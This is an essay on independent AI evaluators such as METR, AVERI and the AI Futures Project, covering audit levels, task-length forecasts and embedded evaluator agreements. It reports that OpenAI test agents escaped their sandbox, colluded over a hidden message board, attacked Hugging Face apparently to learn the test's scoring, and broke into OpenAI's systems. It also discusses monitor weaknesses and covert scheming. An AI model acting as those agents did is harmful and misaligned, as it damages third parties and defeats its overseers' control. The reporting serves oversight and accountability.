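OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a release that barred them from criticising the company. Barnes signed it, and later wrote that she had assumed the clause couldn't let OpenAI sue her for saying something true, because that seemed so absurd. She has since received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. In an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, she and the host, Rob Wiblin, credited Kokotajlo and another former employee, Will Saunders, with having the nerve to object when hundreds of others had put up with it. David Nutt could attack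 the home secretary the day after his dismissal, but a former employee who has promised not to criticise a company is in a much worse position to judge it in public, even if the promise would fail in court. Barnes also sold her OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work.

Brundage left on better terms in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he calls advising the company's executives "essentially my dream job" and encourages most people who could work there to do so. He wanted to publish more freely, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from someone on an AI company's payroll. He also felt he had already told the executives and board most of what he had to say.

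But Brundage also wrote that OpenAI's limits on publishing had "become too much" for him, and Fortune (2024) noted that he wasn't the first person there to have trouble over research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. OpenAI broke up Brundage's team when he left. Obsolete's *End of an Era* took his exit as another sign that the old OpenAI was dead.

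Barnes's case is closer to Brundage's than to Kokotajlo's. At OpenAI she had tested programming models before their release. She says she founded METR because she worried that the world doesn't understand what is happening with AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she argued that people who join AI companies hoping to change their colleagues' minds mostly give up and leave, and that outsiders have a much better record. She made exceptions for people who would build safety measures into products or blow the whistle on serious misconduct. She based the comparison on her own impression of who had succeeded, and she runs an outside institution, so others may judge the record differently.

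Brundage expected the move to end his access to some information about the most advanced systems, a loss that dismissed government advisers would recognise. He thought public information was enough to justify urgency, but checking a particular company's claims also requires non-public information.

### METR's measure of task length

METR began in 2022 as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Barnes's collaborator Paul Christiano had founded. By its own account, it became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. By November 2026 it listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team. METR is a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests AI companies' models or checks their safety claims. It also investigates incidents.

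METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR accepts no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. But the companies give it a lot of free access to their models, a benefit that a company could withdraw.

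METR's best-known product is the time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. David Rein, a METR researcher, explains the procedure in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a second or two, such as spotting which file holds a login key. The longest take about 15 hours.
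2. People with relevant experience do the tasks on the same kind of computer set-up that the AI will use, and METR times them. It has measured times for about two-thirds of the tasks and estimates the rest.
3. The AI model attempts the same tasks.
4. The researchers fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 percent.

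The curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *t* equals *h*, the result is one half. If *h* is four hours and *k* is 1, the model would complete 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks.

Barnes says that models nearly always succeed or nearly always fail at a given task, so it is closer to the truth to say that the model can do about half of four-hour tasks than that it has an even chance on each one. The model may finish such a task in much less than four hours.

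The episode notes for AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with Rein, give a time horizon of four hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the same model at five hours and 20 minutes after METR revised its method. A correction that March cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If the longest tasks take a person about 15 hours, METR can't easily tell a 20-hour model from a 60-hour one.

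The trend is more useful than any single value, because some errors in the method affect every model alike. METR's *Why donate?* puts the horizon's doubling time at about seven months over six years. The January 2026 figures put it at 89 days for the period since 2024.

The hardest question is how well the tasks represent ordinary work. Rein concedes that the material AI companies train their models on resembles METR's tasks more than it resembles a random selection of valuable jobs, so a model could do better on the test than at ordinary work. The people METR timed also hadn't done those exact tasks before. Someone who did them every week would be faster, so the horizon measured against that person would be shorter.

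METR publishes findings that make AI look less impressive. In a randomised trial, it found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. METR would have had little reason to run that trial if it only wanted to raise the alarm.

### A forecast with dates

The AI Futures Project uses METR's trend to forecast when AI developments might happen. It gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor it doesn't name, so it has much the same weakness as Nutt's committee had when it relied on Toby Jackson for money.

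Its first big product was *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. The scenario follows an imaginary AI company month by month and has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". By March 2027 the company has an AI that writes software better than the best human engineers. In support, *AI 2027* suggests that if METR's trend keeps speeding up, AI systems could by then complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person years.

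That deadline hasn't arrived, but the 2026 measurements allow a rough check. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from 16 hours. METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026.

| Assumption | When the 50 percent horizon reaches one working year |
|---|---|
| Every doubling takes four months | July 2028 |
| The first takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time | December 2027 |

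The scenario's claim is harder to meet than either row because it specifies years of work and 80 percent reliability. The 16 hours is only a minimum, so the forecast could still be right. But with four-month doublings, Mythos Preview would have needed a horizon of about 250 hours in March 2026 to reach a working year by March 2027. METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from the month before. On this measure, the scenario looks at least several months too early, and probably more than a year.

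Kokotajlo and his colleagues never claimed to be sure when AGI would arrive. In a funding request, Manifund's *AI Futures Project*, they considered writing another ending with a slower timetable to show that they weren't confident of AGI by 2027 or soon after. Putting the year in the title made their uncertainty harder to convey.

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, and readers can now check almost all of it. The project's website says it "held up well". It correctly predicted American controls on chip exports. It also predicted that AI would play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, which was too late, since Meta's program Cicero was already beating most of its human opponents in 2022. A long scenario contains dozens of claims of very different difficulty, and readers tend to remember the hits, so someone outside the project should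 score every claim against a list drawn up in advance.

### AVERI's four levels of audit

AVERI wants independent auditors to check AI companies' safety claims, much as accountants check their finances. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), Brundage says that AVERI is a think tank and will not go into the auditing business, though it plans some pilot audits. It aimed to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff and all other costs for two years, or about $460,000 per staff member per year. Kahn explains that the few people with the right skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit.

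*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper published with the launch, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's own statements.

| Level | Time and access | Should catch | Could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system from outside, and some internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
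| 2 | Months; some access to the model's workings, decision records and staff | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years; full access to every model, and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; checks on computer hardware and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

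Suppose a company says it always tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks before releasing it. A level 1 auditor would read the policy and run some tests on the model. A level 2 auditor would repeat some of the company's tests and check the records to see whether managers had waited for the results. A level 3 auditor would follow the release decision as it happened, and a level 4 auditor would also look for signs that someone had tampered with the computers that keep the records.

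The paper is useful even if nobody adopts it as a formal standard, because when a company announces that outsiders have tested its model, a journalist or customer can ask which level the test reached. The paper also explains what each level would miss. Level 1, which it describes as the best of current practice, reveals little about the company as a whole. A company could pass with its public product while using a more dangerous model internally, the gap that worries Barnes most.

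It isn't yet a standard that an auditor could follow. Brundage says it offers "only a vision" and that real auditing standards need much more detail. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. They thought level 2 audits would be feasible by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. Nobody can yet carry out a level 4 audit.

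Some of the authors are also employed by organisations that could get more work if auditing expands. These include METR and other groups that test AI models, and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that helps to fund AVERI. That doesn't make the four levels wrong, but it is a reason for people who wouldn't profit from the scheme to test it.

### Anthropic, the rival company

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly out of concern about safety. Anthropic builds and sells the Claude models, so it competes with OpenAI rather than advising it.

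The case for a rival company is that safety researchers need the most powerful systems to work on, and that a successful competitor can show what is commercially possible. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which called for stronger safeguards as models became more capable. METR, which had prototyped the approach, says many other developers have since adopted policies based on it. When California considered an AI safety bill in 2024, several companies said they could never comply, but according to Wiblin, Amodei said complying with the final draft wouldn't be that difficult.

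Critics argue that one more strong competitor gives all the others a reason to hurry, and that a company in a race finds it hard to keep promises that put it at a disadvantage. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Supporters can answer that a pause by one company would only hand the lead to a less careful one, but critics can reply that every company in the race could say the same. Barnes thinks the leading companies often behave reasonably given their incentives, but that together they are being "extremely irresponsible" by the standards of a society that could coordinate.

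She also disputes the first part of the case for a rival company. She thinks freely available models are good enough for most safety research, and that the research would spread more easily if it didn't come from a competitor.

The argument about Anthropic is unlikely to end soon, because nobody can know how the past few years would have gone without it, and Google and OpenAI would have competed anyway. But Anthropic can't do the job of an outside adviser, whatever its intentions. If it reported that an OpenAI model was unsafe, readers would remember that it sells a competing one. METR can publish an unfavorable result about either company without gaining or losing a customer.

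### What funders, companies and critics make of them

The AI companies are willing to work with some of these institutions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with METR on trial risk assessments, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab offered AVERI free use of their models, which costs them little. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Barnes said she wouldn't describe anything METR had done up to then as "meaningful oversight", partly because it worked under confidentiality agreements. METR has since published a pilot report on the risk of AI systems going rogue inside companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part.

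METR's horizon chart has a strong reputation among forecasters. Tim Scarfe, who interviewed Barnes and Rein, said that Kokotajlo had called it probably the most important single piece of evidence on AI timelines. But Kokotajlo's forecasts rely on the chart, and these institutions share funders. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has given to both METR and AVERI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported both METR and the AI Futures Project. Their good opinion of each other is weak evidence because it is not independent, just as the later drug rankings Nutt helped to write were not an outside check on his first.

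Critics have asked whether METR might speed up the technology it warns about. METR's researchers have to get the best possible performance out of a model to find out what it can do, and companies can learn from their methods. Barnes told Wiblin that she found some of the concerns reasonable, but that she thought keeping quiet about what models can do was a poor safety strategy.

AVERI accepts gifts from current and former employees of the leading AI companies, provided they aren't executives. Brundage told Kahn that these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. METR's stricter rule seems safer for an organisation that tests those companies' models, since many employees own shares in the companies.

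Gebru also distrusted philanthropy. Tech Brew quotes her as arguing that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control big philanthropy, so her colleagues could lose their jobs if she antagonised a funder. She planned for DAIR to earn more of its income from consulting on AI ethics, which would make it less dependent on foundations but would also require it to satisfy clients.

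## Do AI companies and governments have to listen to these institutions?

AI companies and governments currently almost never have to listen to these institutions. The US Environmental Protection Agency had to follow a legal procedure when it set its air pollution limits, and the scientists it had dismissed could at least submit a letter. US law has no comparable procedure for deciding whether OpenAI may train or release a model. If OpenAI listens to METR, it does so because it wants to or has promised to.

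Neither METR nor AVERI took over the work of an official AI safety committee that a government had closed, and the evidence they need belongs to private companies. Anyone with access to a university library can read the studies on fine particles, but only a company and the people it lets in can see how its unreleased models behave.

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing a model just before its release is too late to catch some of the worst problems. Evaluators therefore also want to see training records and monitoring logs, talk to staff, and publish what they find. A company can refuse any one of these requests even if it grants the others, so it might open its records but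 redact half the report.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. A week later, according to The Decoder, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. By 29 July, METR had agreed terms with OpenAI for an investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

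METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out those terms. METR could answer seven questions, six of them close to ones it had proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives a narrower window starting on 7 July, when nearly all the records METR read begin. The terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's fixes would work.

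Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, visited OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in all.

| What METR had | What METR lacked |
|---|---|
| More than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged | Records of the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
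| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | Any way to run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Free use of OpenAI's models for analysis, worth about $400,000 | A sight of OpenAI's own report before publication |

At first the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last of their return visits they received 1,196, some of them duplicates, from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. To look for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. The check was useful, but OpenAI had also supplied the messages,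 so it could not reveal anything missing from both the messages and the transcripts.

Nobody could read that much material in six days, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack. Wijk said the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express. METR also admitted that it could not rule out deliberate deception by the agents doing the analysis.

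The report, published on 26 August, described about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately but had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general account of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it.

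### What OpenAI changed

On the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announced new safeguards. OpenAI was isolating its test environments more strictly and now required automated monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they used tools in training or tests. Staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI was also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

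These are substantial changes, but METR's report probably caused few of them. OpenAI had been investigating since 19 July, with outside advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike, and had paused some training before METR published. OpenAI's account of the incident drew partly on METR's work, so METR may well have helped the company understand it. But neither organisation attributes any particular safeguard to METR's findings.

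There is stronger evidence that a less public review had influence. METR and Redwood also examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents that summer and found several weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed where they affected its production safeguards (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). The reviewers had not verified the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The company acted on the findings, but outsiders have to rely on its account and the reviewers' for most of the details.

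### From September's pledges to November's contracts

On 12 September, after Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can follow a model's development instead of receiving a finished model to test.

Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Several evaluators had published an open letter against this kind of overlap. The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators should be financially independent of the company they assess.

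That update, on 15 October, announced a more convincing arrangement with METR. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story). OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed on 16 November. The Apollo terms are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

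| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Models and records needed to test four agreed claims |
| Talking to staff | Much as with a colleague | Employees OpenAI has approved; others only after Apollo involves the company |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
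| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

METR may say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish.

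Apollo will check four claims about whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers. These concern whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR's job is more open-ended, since it can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which models learn from rewards). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy.

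Apollo's statement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes a term that could matter a great deal because it restricts what Apollo can publish. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

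Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and notes that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but Altman's phrase doesn't describe what OpenAI has offered so far, because few employees need approval before discussing their work with a colleague.

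Staff also have to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this (Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report). Outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and an evaluator with six people and four months needs insiders to tell it where to look.

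### What the law adds

Anthropic compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, companies agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but they choose which one, so the accord doesn't require them to listen to any particular institution. It has had some effect. OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

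Illinois goes further by requiring audits of large AI developers from 2028, though not necessarily by METR. A developer that finds METR too critical could presumably hire a consultancy instead, so the law's effect depends largely on how strictly the state defines independence and what records an auditor can demand. California's register of AI auditors is meant to help customers and officials tell who does this work, but being listed doesn't by itself give an auditor access to a company.

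The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access, including to source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An expert appointed by the Commission would have close to a statutory role. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. It is less clear how far the Commission's powers extend to a research model that a company never releases, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

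California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In the lawsuit, the state can ask a judge to make OpenAI hand over records, which METR could only request. Companies now decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, but Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act in Congress, wants to make reporting mandatory.

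### Would former employees' institutions qualify?

The published conditions don't disqualify people who have worked for an AI company. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. Only expertise and independence are qualities of the evaluator, since the company has to grant the other two. Experts appointed under the EU's AI Act must similarly be competent and independent of any AI provider.

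METR meets these tests better than the other institutions founded by former staff. It has the technical skill, takes no payment from AI companies and has already worked with the European AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. AVERI does not intend to become an auditing firm, but its four levels could help Illinois decide how deep an audit should go. The AI Futures Project makes forecasts and DAIR studies AI's effects on communities, so neither is an obvious candidate.

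If developers pay for the Illinois audits, as companies pay for financial audits, METR could conduct them only if it dropped its rule against taking developers' money or got donors to cover the cost. Large consultancies have no such rule and far more staff, so they may well get most of the work.

### Can evaluators criticise the companies that let them in?

METR says in a footnote to its August report that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that it knew the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. These considerations affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. OpenAI had also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. METR stands by its substantive conclusions and describes the limits of the investigation at length, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher if METR didn't depend on companies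 inviting it back.

METR needed approval from the four participating companies to disclose non-public information in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told the New York Times that outside assessors get access to nuclear and aviation systems even though those industries also have intellectual property to protect. Her comparison is a good answer to the claim that trade secrets make proper access impossible. But regulators in those industries can require access, and METR can't gain that power through negotiation.

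A second objection is that evaluators share funders, employers and friends. Redwood's involvement in METR's investigation shows how small the field is. Yet Greenblatt's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said publicly that the investigation covered only a small part of what had happened, and arguably not the most important part. People in this circle evidently do speak up, although Shlegeris was criticising the limits OpenAI had set and not his colleagues' findings. A second team with different funders and access to the same transcripts would be a better safeguard. OpenAI's four assessors don't provide this check, because each has a different job.

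Former employees may also own shares in their old company or hold a grudge against it. Anthropic's conditions bar evaluators from owning shares in the company they evaluate, and Beth Barnes sold hers, but grudges are harder to rule out. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in protest and still attacks it in the press, so the company could reasonably object if he led an audit of it. Anyone who suspected David Nutt of bias against the British government could change the weights in his drug ranking and recalculate the totals, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can reread the 1,300 transcripts. Evaluators therefore need stricter rules on personal interests than the dismissed government advisers did, but a ban on all former staff would exclude many of the people who know where a company keeps its records and which questions to ask.

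### Where the comparison with government advisers fails

| | Air pollution panel | Vaccine Integrity Project | Outside AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official model to copy | A panel that the government had closed | ACIP's evidence reviews | None |
| Main evidence | Published studies | Published studies | Companies' models, records and staff |
| Who can withhold evidence | Nobody, for most of it | The CDC, for unpublished safety data | The company under assessment |
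| Can other experts repeat the work? | Yes | Yes | Only if the company lets them in |
| Who can act on the findings | The environment agency | Medical societies, states, insurers and doctors | Mainly the company |

The vaccine project is the closer match in terms of access, but it can still do most of its work using medical journals. An AI evaluator without company records has only the released model and what the company has chosen to say about it.

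The air pollution scientists advised an agency that regulated other people's factories and engines. When METR examines OpenAI, it has to persuade the company itself, which also decides what METR can inspect. When Andrew Wheeler ignored the scientists' panel, its members could wait for an election and a new administrator. Customers and investors can put pressure on AI companies, but the public can't vote out the executives.

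The vaccine project could also bypass an unwilling health secretary, because states, insurers and doctors were free to follow the medical societies. AI evaluators have few such allies so far. Customers can refuse to buy a model after reading an unfavorable report, but that has little effect on a model the company uses only internally.

The evaluators have received more cooperation than the dismissed scientists did. Wheeler never invited the scientists into his agency, gave them its internal records or told them that he had fixed the faults they found. OpenAI had done all three for METR by late October, three months after the review of its monitoring system began. No law or change of government was needed, but OpenAI could have stopped at any point. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little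 influence on development decisions. No published terms oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to delay a model when an evaluator advises it.
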